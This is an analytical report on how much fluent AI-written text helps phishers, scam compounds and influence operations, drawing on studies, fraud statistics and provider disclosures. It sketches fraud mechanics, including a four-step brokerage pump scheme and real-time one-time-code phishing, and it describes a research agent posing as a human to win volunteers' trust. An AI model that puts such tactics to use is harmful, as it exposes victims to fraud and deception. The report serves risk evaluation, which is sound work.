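People most often need to interpret the experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them about the phishing or that they would record clicks. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email.

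The generic email advertised a $320 research workshop. The researchers took ordinary spam from their own inboxes and edited it until email services stopped blocking it. The email greeted the reader as "Dear Researcher" and contained at least one grammar error, "I hope this email find you well".

Human experts wrote the second email, which offered work as a research assistant at a well-known university. Everyone in its group received the same text, so it suited students and researchers in general and did not mention anyone's own work.

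For the third group, a program using GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a personal email, for example proposing a collaboration related to the participant's latest paper. The fourth group got emails from the same system, but a person could correct them first and changed the text in 48% of cases, usually by only one or a few words.

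| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam | 3 of 26 | 11.5% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 53.8% |
| Written by AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56.0% |

(The counts are the ones that the published percentages imply.)

The AI had an uplift of about 4.5 times over the generic scam (54% versus 12%, both rounded) and none over the experts. Both results are correct, but neither measures what a chatbot adds for a scammer with weak English, because no group received an email by a non-native writer who had used a translator or grammar checker.

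The comparison with the generic scam doesn't isolate the effect of language, because that email asked for $320 while the others offered a job or a collaboration. The AI's emails also drew on research about the reader, which may well have mattered more than the writing. When Heiding and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, about 40% of those who answered in each AI group said the personal content made them trust the email. About 20% said so in the expert group, and nobody did in the generic group. The AI's and experts' emails did equally well on presentation, which covered spelling, grammar and layout.

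The researchers accidentally tested the effect of an error on a small scale. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to cover the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 people clicked, and only one person mentioned the error afterwards. Of the 13 people whose email was correct, 5 clicked (38%). A larger link is easier to click, so this is weak evidence that carelessness makes an email more effective. But if the mistake did raise the click rate, the experts' overall rate of 54% is too high, and the AI emails may have done better than theirs.

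The groups are too small to show whether the AI's click rate differed from the experts'. By a standard approximation, the AI's true rate could have been anywhere from 28 percentage points below the experts' to 27 points above it. The evidence that the AI outperformed the generic scam is much stronger, though its click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14 times the scam's.

The study has other limits. The participants were mostly students and academics who had just told a research project what they worked on, so an email about research would have seemed natural. Only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and some of the other 41 may never have opened the email. The study also measured nothing after the click, so it doesn't show whether clicking would have led to a loss.

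### Equal click rates at different costs

The result against the experts supports the second view, which counts lower cost, more than the first. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research a target by hand and write a personal email. The automated system needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

They then estimated profits. In their middle case, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure taken from legitimate online marketing, and each payment is worth $136. An email from the experts or the AI would therefore bring in about

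0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

In the model, an expert spends 30 minutes on each email and loses about $2 an hour if wages are set at the Russian average of $5.47 an hour. An attacker using the AI spends a minute on each email and makes about $95 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of building the system, which the researchers put at $16,120. The attacker would need to write to about 10,200 people to recover it.

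The gap is smaller for the emails that Heiding and colleagues tested. Their model counts 30 minutes of writing for each recipient, but their experts spent 30 minutes on one text for all 24. That is 75 seconds per recipient, which raises the expert's earnings to about $77 an hour. The AI's cost advantage therefore depends mostly on how varied the targets are, since, as Heiding and colleagues point out, a single text that suits 24 academics won't suit a large and mixed audience.

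### Later comparisons of AI and human writing

AI models quickly got better at writing phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues note that in several studies from 2023, AI-written phishing matched experts' only with a person's help. They judged that 25% of AI-written emails from that year needed no changes, compared with 71% of those they tested in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so its tie with human experts is better read as a minimum for what current models can do than as an estimate of it.

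Later research has not cleanly measured how much attackers gain from better writing. *The effect of different spear phishing e-mails on consumer vulnerability*, a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, showed participants either AI-written or human-written spear phishing and asked them to respond as if they were the recipient. It found no significant difference between the two. People who knew more about the signs of phishing were less vulnerable.

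A small workplace study also suggests that a message's author matters less than its subject. The study had 25 participants, according to *study finds some staff cannot spot ai written phishing messages*, an article from Paubox, which sells secure email. The only difference that held up after statistical correction concerned the message's theme. Job-related messages passed the researchers' threshold for a click 38% of the time, compared with 19% for messages about hobbies and 17% for ones based on social media activity.

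*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a larger gap in favour of AI, but with a different comparison group, real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group. Participants rated the AI-written emails as natural and relevant, and as less suspicious than the real phishing emails. The AI had used the targets' public social media posts, so this is again a comparison between tailored emails and ordinary ones. Among 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious (a rank correlation of −0.49). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and in two of the ten least suspicious. All 35 emails were written by AI and scored well on natural language, which suggests that something other than grammar made some seem more suspicious than others.

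Researchers have also tested AI-written phishing emails without comparing them to human-written ones. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Some clicked, which shows that the emails can work, but the study doesn't measure uplift. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) used only AI-written emails, varied how much workplace detail each contained, and asked participants what they would do.

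These experiments are strong evidence that personal and workplace details matter. Finding those details and building an email around them goes well beyond what Grammarly did in 2021, so AI phishing can't be dismissed as just better grammar. But an evaluator also can't credit the success of a fully automated attack to polishing or translation, because a scammer who has ChatGPT fix his invoice email gets none of the research on the target.

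Translation is an even larger gap. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in English, the language in which attackers have had the most practice and the best tools. Bad translations may have given more protection to readers of languages such as Icelandic or Igbo, because fewer foreign scammers could write those languages and older software handled many of them poorly. If so, experiments in English will underestimate how much fluent AI translation helps scammers in those languages.

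### Email filters

Errors could also protect people indirectly, by helping spam filters catch the message. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that scammers might adopt AI if they believe an error-free email is less likely to end up as spam, but they don't test whether that belief is right.

Filters often blocked the generic email that Heiding and colleagues were preparing because it contained text or links that people had already reported as spam. Such filters look for known material, so correcting the grammar helps an attacker only because it changes the text. A chatbot helps more than a grammar checker, since it can write a different email for every recipient and leave the filter nothing to match. The attacker gains from this variety, so clumsy emails would work just as well against the filter if no two were the same.

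Filters can use language models too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 363 phishing emails was. It caught 97.25% of them, missing ten. It caught 81% of the 53 ordinary phishing emails in the set, which is also ten misses, so it must have flagged all 301 AI-written emails and all nine written by experts. It often cited the sender's address and other details about the sender as reasons for suspicion.

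Fluent writing did not help those emails get past this detector. A filter that flagged every email would also catch every scam, though, so false alarms matter too. Claude cleared all 18 legitimate emails in the test, but a company that handles a million genuine emails a day needs a false alarm rate far lower than a sample of 18 can establish.

### Advice to look for bad grammar

Security staff have long told people to watch for mistakes. *The clever reason scammers can't spell* (Reid, 2019), a page for computer users at the University of St Andrews, discusses spelling and grammar mistakes as one of the tell-tale signs of phishing. Reid wrote that scammers include the occasional mistake because it works, and credited the idea to Cormac Herley, although Herley's argument was about far-fetched stories.

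Newer advice has moved away from treating bad grammar as a warning sign. KnowBe4's *The ‘Urgency Trap’* (2026) warns that AI has made phishing emails more polished and harder to spot. In a poll by the company, which sells security training, 34% of respondents named pressure to act quickly as the main sign of a fraudulent email, more than named unknown senders, requests for sensitive information or poor spelling. The poll records what people say, so it doesn't show that they would resist an urgent email.

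The old advice to be suspicious of an email full of mistakes is still reasonable. But people may also infer from it that a well-written email is probably safe, and Blythe and colleagues' archive shows that this inference was already risky in 2011.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how quickly the second claim can fail. Suppose an inbox holds 900 genuine emails, 10% of them with language errors, and 100 phishing emails, 85% of them with errors, as in the collection that Neil and colleagues studied. Only 15 of the 825 error-free emails are phishing, or 1.8%, compared with 10% of the whole inbox, so clean writing is a good reason to trust an email. If scammers polish their emails until only 20% contain errors, 80 of the 890 error-free emails are phishing. That is 9%, so an error-free email is then almost as likely to be phishing as any other email in the inbox.

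| | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of error-free emails that are phishing | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Share of emails with errors that are phishing | 49% | 18% |

Errors also become a weaker warning of fraud, because a larger share of the remaining errors are in honest emails. If readers kept treating mistakes as a sign of fraud, they would wrongly suspect people who write in a second language without using a chatbot.

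In the study that Paubox describes, some participants took perfect grammar as a sign that a machine had written the message, and typos as proof of a human author. A scammer who learns this can ask a chatbot to add a few typos.

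## Did fraud change when fluent text became cheap?

ChatGPT made fluent text nearly free in November 2022. If clumsy writing had been limiting fraud, fraud should have grown after that date, most of all in languages that scammers had found hard to write. Fraud statistics, email archives and interviews with scammers can help test this, though many things besides language changed in the same years.

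### Phishing in Japan before and after ChatGPT

Japan should show the effect clearly, because few foreigners speak Japanese. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember of the email security company Proofpoint said that phishing in Japanese was rare for many years because hackers couldn't speak the language or match the culture. The security company Rapid7 (2023) found that English had been the most common language since 2021 in phishing for the customer data of Japanese financial firms, which it took as a sign of the language barrier.

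Proofpoint believes that AI has helped scammers get past the language barrier. Unnatural wording used to give scam emails in Japanese away, the company said, but generative AI now helps scammers write natural sentences. Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. It analysed the 240 million that contained sender data and found that 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025).

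Japan's records make this explanation less convincing. The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan collects suspicious emails and text messages, mostly forwarded by the public. The talk *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* by Kato (加藤, 2026), who heads the council's steering committee, gives the annual number of reports.

| Year | Phishing reports | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | |
| 2020 | 224,676 | 4.0 |
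| 2021 | 526,504 | 2.3 |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 1.4 |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can have had almost no effect on that year's total. Reports rose 17-fold between 2019 and 2022, and 2.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. Large numbers of phishers were therefore already getting past any barrier the language posed without a chatbot.

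Proofpoint's own timeline has the same problem, because the company dates the start of the surge in malicious emails to about February 2022, according to The Sun Malaysia (2025), nine months before ChatGPT was released.

Someone who favours the AI explanation could answthat the earlier growth looks large because it started from a small base. In absolute numbers, annual reports rose by about 913,000 in the first three years and by about 1.49 million in the next three. Proofpoint's monthly count also jumped in 2025, from between 100 and 200 million emails to more than 500 million. AI may well have contributed to these later increases, but the figures don't show how much.

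Phishers could manage without good Japanese because they could reuse one text. Kato describes campaigns in which every email had the same text except for the company's name. A phisher who needs a single text can copy a real notice from a bank or pay somebody to write one. If a translator charges $100 (an invented price) and the text goes to 10 million people, the translation costs a thousandth of a cent per email.

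The same arithmetic suggests that mass phishing wouldn't need a chatbot even in a small language. Spread over only 200,000 inboxes, the translator's fee would be a twentieth of a cent per email. If speakers of small languages used to receive less phishing, it may have been because few phishers bothered with them. A chatbot would still make it easier to start phishing in a small language, since a foreign phisher would no longer have to find and trust a translator.

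### What else changed in Japan

*フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向（2025年版）* (Hiratsuka [平塚], 2025), a talk from the organisation that runs the council's office, lists reasons for the rise in reports. Phishers began sending emails in bulk around 2018. The pandemic then moved shopping online, and criminals switched from cloned cards and face-to-face fraud to phishing. Japanese companies and email providers were also slow to adopt checks on whether an email comes from the address it shows. Hiratsuka adds that Japan's spam filtering was weaker than in Europe and the United States, but doesn't list language as a reason.

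Attackers also got better software. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* describes a phishing kit, a ready-made package for running fake websites, that was used in the largest campaigns in Proofpoint's data. Chinese-speaking attackers use it to impersonate well-known consumer and finance brands and steal passwords and payment details, and it has several ways of avoiding detection. Such a kit removes several obstacles for phishers at once, so a rise in phishing after its arrival is weak evidence about the wording of the emails.

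From February 2025, phishers routed links through Google Translate's web address, which filters were slow to recognise as malicious. The technique had nothing to do with translation. According to Hiratsuka, it appeared in nearly half of a month's reports for some of the impersonated brands.

The sharpest change in 2025 came from a new way to collect money. Japanese brokers had tightened identity checks on withdrawals, so a thief with a stolen password couldn't easily empty an account. Kato explains how attackers got around this:

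1. The attacker buys a cheap, rarely traded share.
2. He logs in to victims' brokerage accounts with passwords stolen by phishing, and sells the shares they own.
3. He uses the victims' money to buy the rarely traded share at a high price.
4. The price rises, and he sells his own holding at a profit.

Unauthorised trades of this kind came to about ¥739 billion in 2025. That figure counts both sales and purchases, so it is much larger than the victims' losses. The number of phishing emails in brokers' names jumped between March and May and passed 70,000 in May, according to Adnkronos' *4.2 B. Yen Stolen in Online Fraud in Japan in 1st Half* (2025). Florêncio and Herley argued that the difficulty of collecting the money limits password theft more than the difficulty of persuading people. The brokerage frauds fit this argument well, because the emails multiplied when a stolen brokerage password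 became worth something.

Losses from fraudulent online bank transfers rose from about ¥1.5 billion in 2022 to ¥8.7 billion in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and reached ¥10.4 billion in 2025. This timing is more suggestive of chatbots, but Kato attributes the increase partly to "real-time phishing", in which the victim types a one-time code into a fake site and the attacker enters it on the bank's real site before it expires. This defeats a safeguard that had protected many accounts, however well the email was written. More fluent emails may also have brought more people to the fake sites, but the loss figures can't separate the two effects.

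A sharp drop in phishing reports in February 2026 gives a cleaner test. Kato reports the drop and attributes it to the disruption of botnets and malicious proxies, which are networks of hijacked devices that attackers send their traffic through. Most emails from Chinese internet addresses had probably travelled through these networks, and their share of the total fell from about 70% to about 5%.

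Phishing reports were still low in June, at 72,370, according to emailexpert's *Japan’s anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* (2026). That is about a third of the monthly average for 2025, even though June included a surge that the council traced to hijacked mailboxes at Japanese internet providers. Phishers still had the same chatbots, but they had lost a way to deliver their emails and partly recovered when they found another.

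The council's published counts leave out emails that a spam filter caught, so better filtering may explain some of the fall. The counts also cover only emails that people recognised and reported, so they don't measure how many people were deceived. If chatbots made phishing more persuasive, people might report less of it.

### Business email and spam written with AI

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to estimate how many attackers took up the new tools. They studied unsolicited and malicious emails in English from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the method.

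Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so the researchers assumed that people wrote everything sent before ChatGPT's release. They trained software to detect AI-written text and ran it on those older emails, counting anything it flagged as a false alarm. This gave them a false alarm rate to apply to newer emails.

An example with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Suppose the detector flags 1% of human emails by mistake, catches 80% of AI emails, and flags 15% of the emails in a later month. If s is the share written by AI, then

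0.80 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s) = 0.15

which gives s ≈ 0.18, or 18%. The method goes wrong if human style changes, for example because people who read a lot of chatbot text start to write like it.

The researchers estimated that AI had generated at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks by April 2025. Both shares had risen steadily since ChatGPT's release, but the share in spam rose much faster. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, calls the study the first academic work to measure AI's role in such attacks.

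The AI-generated emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they did not convey significantly more or less urgency. Attackers also seemed to be producing reworded copies of the same email, perhaps to see which got past filters or attracted more clicks. Barracuda concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to refine their emails and possibly their English, and that their tactics had stayed the same.

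Attackers do polish their text, but uptake has been slow in business email compromise. Almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the detectors still attributed only about one such email in seven to AI. An attacker who impersonates a supplier has more reason than a spammer to get every sentence right, and polishing costs him almost nothing, so the slow uptake is a reason to doubt that polishing brings in much more money there.

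Several things could make that figure misleading. Many of these attackers may already write good English. Their emails can be only a sentence or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyze, so the true share may be higher. The researchers also studied emails that Barracuda had detected. If polished emails escape detection more often, the collection contains too few of them.

Spammers may have adopted AI faster because they gain more from varying their text to get past filters. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* would fit this explanation. In its experiment with 7,700 participants, personalized emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, whether people or AI had written the generic ones.

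Hoxhunt, a company that trains staff to spot phishing, has newer figures. *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that AI-generated emails made up less than 5% of the phishing Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, and then increased 14-fold late in the year. Hoxhunt's 5% and Barracuda's 51% come from different collections of email, so they don't necessarily conflict. If fluency was what phishers wanted, they probably wouldn't have waited three years, because chatbots could write fluent English from the start. Easier automation seems a likelier reason for the jump at the end of 2025.

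Most of the recipients in Barracuda's data were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who impersonate a supplier in a language they can't write. AI should help those attackers most. The hacking group that used ChatGPT for phishing in Chinese, English and Japanese is a rough parallel, though it was after information, not payments. OpenAI thought the advantage this group sought came from fluency, localisation and persistence, and probably meant fewer language errors. OpenAI didn't know how many recipients were fooled, or how many a 2021 machine translation would have fooled.

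### Conversations in a language the scammer doesn't speak

The evidence that poor language skills limit scammers is strongest for scams that involve chatting with a victim for weeks. These scammers have to understand and answer messages they couldn't have prepared for, whereas a phisher can reuse one good text for months.

One worker told Gressel and colleagues, "I do not speak a single word English", and said that ChatGPT was "much better than google translate" because it could use different emotional tones. In the compounds the researchers studied, workers used ChatGPT to chat with victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Thirty of the 34 insiders interviewed about AI said that workers had instructions to reach it through a VPN, which hides the user's location. This extra effort suggests that managers thought the tool made a difference.

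Other practices were still at an early stage, and fewer than 35% of those insiders reported them. Some crews had a model write many versions of the opening "wrong number" message. Some managers handed out collections of prompts that had worked well, including one that asked for a Spanish translation in a warm and affectionate tone. In a few trials, one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, which would ease the staff shortage that limited the invented crew.

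But these operations had grown large before 2024, when the researchers say ChatGPT became their main writing tool. Managers gave new recruits scripts to copy and paste and trained them to manipulate people. They could also recruit workers who spoke the victims' language, often by trafficking them. With ChatGPT, a worker who speaks no English can target English-speaking victims, so managers can draw on more people and move them between countries more easily. The interviews don't show how much more money this brings in, because the researchers had no accounts of earnings from before and after.

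Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could build trust by itself. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent posing as one. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

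Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI agent's requests and 18% of the human partners'. They also rated the agent as more trustworthy overall (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

The percentages imply that 10 of 22 people installed the agent's app and 4 of 22 installed the human partner's, so the gap in compliance is less certain than it looks. If those four were also among the ten, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them were, it would occur about 18% of the time. The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier as a project it was helping a friend with.

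Even if the whole gap is real, fluency probably didn't cause it. Everyone chatted in English, and all the volunteers said they were proficient in it. They praised the agent for being attentive and a good listener. The researchers had made its writing less polished by breaking up long messages, loosening the punctuation and adding small typos, because perfect text would have revealed that it was an AI. The experiment doesn't test translation, but it is evidence that AI can take over the work of conversation, which would remove the labour cost at the centre of Herley's model.

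In 2025 the insiders still considered full automation too expensive, since trafficked workers cost less than a model's output. An evaluator can't assume this is still true, because the price of using a model of a given quality has been falling quickly.

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes similar operations from the AI provider's perspective. Scammers mostly asked ChatGPT to do simple tasks, such as translation. All the scam operations that OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale.

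In one case, an operation probably based in Cambodia sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including that of an OpenAI investigator. The messages invited people to join a WhatsApp group about investing. Anyone who joined saw a lively discussion among half a dozen people, one of them an "investment expert" and the rest investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had made up the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in one block.

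Older software could have translated that block too, but probably not as well. The trick depends on six people sounding like six different Americans, and it would fail if the translation gave them all the same stiff English. But the scammers could have prepared the discussion once and paid a translator, as a phisher can with an email. Workers at another operation, also probably in Cambodia, pasted what appeared to be victims' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert. They had fewer alternatives because they needed replies within minutes and in character. A hired translator who could supply those would have been working almost as one of the scammers.

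OpenAI sees only the scammers who use its models, so its report can't show how many others manage without AI. Translation was the most common kind of request, but it may not have been the most profitable, since a crew may translate a thousand routine greetings for every message that persuades somebody to pay.

### What fraud totals can and can't show

National totals directly measure losses, the outcome evaluators ultimately care about. Americans reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of this to investment fraud, $3 billion to business email compromise and $929 million to romance fraud. Romance baiting is both investment fraud and romance fraud, so it could be counted under either.

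The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 data. The reported losses totaled $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the losses for two types of fraud.

| Type | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
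| Business email compromise | $3 billion | just over $30 million | 1% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low. A victim may recognise a cloned voice or a fake video afterwards, but a well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The figures also cover all uses of AI, so they don't show how much of the reported $893 million involved text.

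These figures don't measure uplift either. If Barracuda's 14% applied to losses as well as to emails, AI-written emails would account for $420 million of the $3 billion lost to business email compromise, 14 times the FBI's figure. Suppose those emails took in 20% more money than the ones the attackers would otherwise have sent. Without AI, the attackers would have taken $420 million / 1.2 = $350 million, so the uplift would be $70 million. The 20% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. If it were zero, the uplift from better writing would also be zero, even with the same number of AI-written emails and the same losses.

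Changes over time are no easier to interpret, because a single group can shift a total. The Anti-Phishing Working Group reported that attempts to obtain wire transfers through business email compromise rose 136% in the last quarter of 2025. The company that collected the data attributed the increase to one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which it estimated sends as many as 6 million highly targeted emails a month. It would be hard to tailor that many emails by hand, but a program that fills in names and job titles could do it even if the emails were no more fluent than before.

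Counts of phishing websites don't show a lasting rise since ChatGPT's release. APWG recorded about 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, hardly more than the year before. Attacks increased again in 2026, and June had the highest monthly total in more than three years, at 425,808. But APWG (2026) counted 597,789 in April 2023, when chatbots were new and much less capable. These counts are stronger evidence against a large increase in the number of attacks than against an improvement in their quality.

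### The frauds that language was limiting

Mass phishing shows the least sign of having been limited by language. In Japan it grew fastest before chatbots, and later rose and fell with phishers' ability to deliver emails and collect money. If a new model writes better phishing emails in Japanese, evaluators should expect that improvement to add little harm unless the model also helps phishers deliver the emails or collect money.

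Business email compromise is harder to judge. In English, most attackers apparently saw no urgent need for AI. They may have needed it more in other languages, since a finance department has reason to suspect a long-standing supplier who suddenly writes badly. Records of payments lost by companies in, say, Portugal or Finland would settle this if they were broken down by the language of the email and whether the attacker could speak it.

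Language very probably did limit frauds that depend on long conversations between people with no common language. Workers switched from Google Translate to ChatGPT and used it every day, and it let people who spoke no English do a job that takes up most of a crew's time. Even in these frauds, language was one of several limits. A crew could get around it by recruiting or trafficking people who spoke the right language, so AI translation saves the crew the cost and delay of finding them and lets it earn money from victims it could not otherwise have talked to.

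## Did influence operations gain from fluent text?

An influence operation collects no payments, so its gains are harder to measure than a scammer's. Fluent text could help propagandists publish more, persuade more of their readers, or reach more real people. Each of these can improve without the others, and an operation that doubles its output but has no readers gains nothing. Fluent text could also keep an operation hidden for longer, since clumsy language has helped investigators recognise several campaigns.

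### Campaigns that bad language helped expose

Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation that began in January 2014 and was still posting in early 2020. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois et al., 2020) traced at least 2,500 items to it, in seven languages and on more than 300 websites. The operators forged letters and tweets by Western politicians, posted them on internet forums as leaks, and spread the stories in other languages.

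The operators' English contained mistakes typical of Russian speakers. They misused "the", as in "first the Europe, then the world", and got the word order of questions wrong, as in "Why the truth is concealed?" Nimmo and colleagues used these errors only as supporting evidence and called them "wholly insufficient for attribution alone". Facebook had already linked the operation to Russia through technical traces. The choice of targets also suggested a Russian origin, since the operators began attacking Turkey a week after it shot down a Russian jet.

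Better English would have removed one clue among several but probably wouldn't have won many readers. The operators usually created an account, posted once and abandoned it within an hour, so most posts started with no followers. Almost none drew measurable engagement. The one real success was a leak of US-UK trade documents before Britain's 2019 election, and those documents were apparently genuine. The writing may also have done some damage, because forum users ridiculed some of the stories or called the posters Russian trolls.

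Clumsy translation still turns up in much newer operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the website of the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts in Israel. One of its articles about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call a government of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use the Russian word, so OpenAI concluded that the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

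The people promoting this website used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute's articles and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Yet the articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and the profile of a related Telegram channel offered Americans "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An evaluator who assumes that propagandists will polish everything they publish may therefore overestimate the uplift.

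This operation's use of ChatGPT also helped expose it. OpenAI began by investigating the AI-written posts, which led it to the website. Polishing text with a company-hosted chatbot can remove a clue that readers might notice, but it can also give the company evidence of the operation. Propagandists can avoid that risk by running an open model on their own computers.

Investigators are more likely to notice a campaign with strange grammar, so such cases don't show how often propagandists write badly. Investigators also usually need evidence besides the language. DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026) combined linguistic, technical and behavioural traces to identify a Polish-language news site as a likely foreign operation.

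### Mass production with poor translations

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites unrelated to the Russian newspapers of the same name, shows how much propagandists can publish without fluent text. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, covered at least 193 of these sites and found no original content on them. The sites relay material from other sources, such as Russian news outlets and Telegram channels.

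According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), the Pravda network's sites appear to be fully automated. By early 2025 they targeted more than 83 countries and regions, and some published in languages as small as Welsh and Basque. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) puts the network's output at more than 6 million articles, with a new one every few seconds.

Many of the Pravda network's translations are poor. The Government of Slovenia's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025) infers from the awkward language and many grammatical errors that the text was machine translated. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* describes similar problems on the Georgian site, which publishes more than 100 articles a day.

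DFRLab does not name the translation software, so it isn't clear whether a large language model translates the articles. The network wouldn't need one to reach this volume, because ordinary machine translation could handle it. If an average article has 300 words (an assumption), 6 million articles contain 1.8 billion words, and Google Translate was already handling over 100 billion words a day in 2016. A better model could improve the text, but it would add little to the number of articles.

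The network's audience is harder to judge. ISD found hundreds of media webpages that linked to the network's articles. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* reports more than 1,900 links on 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The Russian edition had 922 entries connected with the network, and the Ukrainian edition had 580 articles that cited it. Most of the Wikipedia links were therefore in languages that Russian propagandists could write without a chatbot.

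CheckFirst is also concerned about the effect on large language models. A clumsy sentence that would put off a human reader can still end up in a model's training data, so fluency may matter less if the text is partly meant to influence chatbots.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but employed no real journalists. It belonged to a Russian operation that planted false stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

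In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found that the site switched to AI around 20 September 2023. Before then, its operators copied articles word for word from other outlets, mostly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. Afterward, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day. One article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

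Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. That comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch, when output had slumped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The range of topics also widened. They can't rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time.

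To measure persuasion, the researchers drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analyzed responses from 880 American adults. Participants read an article, rated how far they agreed with its main claim, and judged the website's credibility. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim much more than people who had not read it. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the website's credibility about the same for both.

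The operators had been stealing articles from English-language outlets before they had GPT-3, so their text was presumably already fluent. Because the study compares AI-written text with this stolen text, it can't show whether polishing makes propaganda more persuasive. A propagandist who writes his own articles in poor English might have gained more.

Output rose, even though rewriting an article takes more work than copying it, because the operators could draw on more sources. The few outlets that suited their politics published a limited number of articles on a limited range of topics. With GPT-3, the operators could take a story from Fox News and add the slant they wanted, such as a cynical tone about NATO. They also used AI to translate Russian state media into English and to score articles by importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

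Of these tasks, free software in 2021 could have done only the translation. The study doesn't show how much of the 2.4-fold increase came from translation and how much from rewriting or automatic selection.

Most of the extra articles were probably background that made the site look like a real newspaper. The operation invented its most damaging stories, such as the one about the yachts, and needed a convincing place to publish them. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read either kind of article, so the study provides evidence about production and persuasion but not reach.

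### Whether cleaner text persuades more people

An earlier experiment comes closer to comparing clumsy and fluent propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from real covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. Their prompts contained one or two sentences with the original article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

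Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
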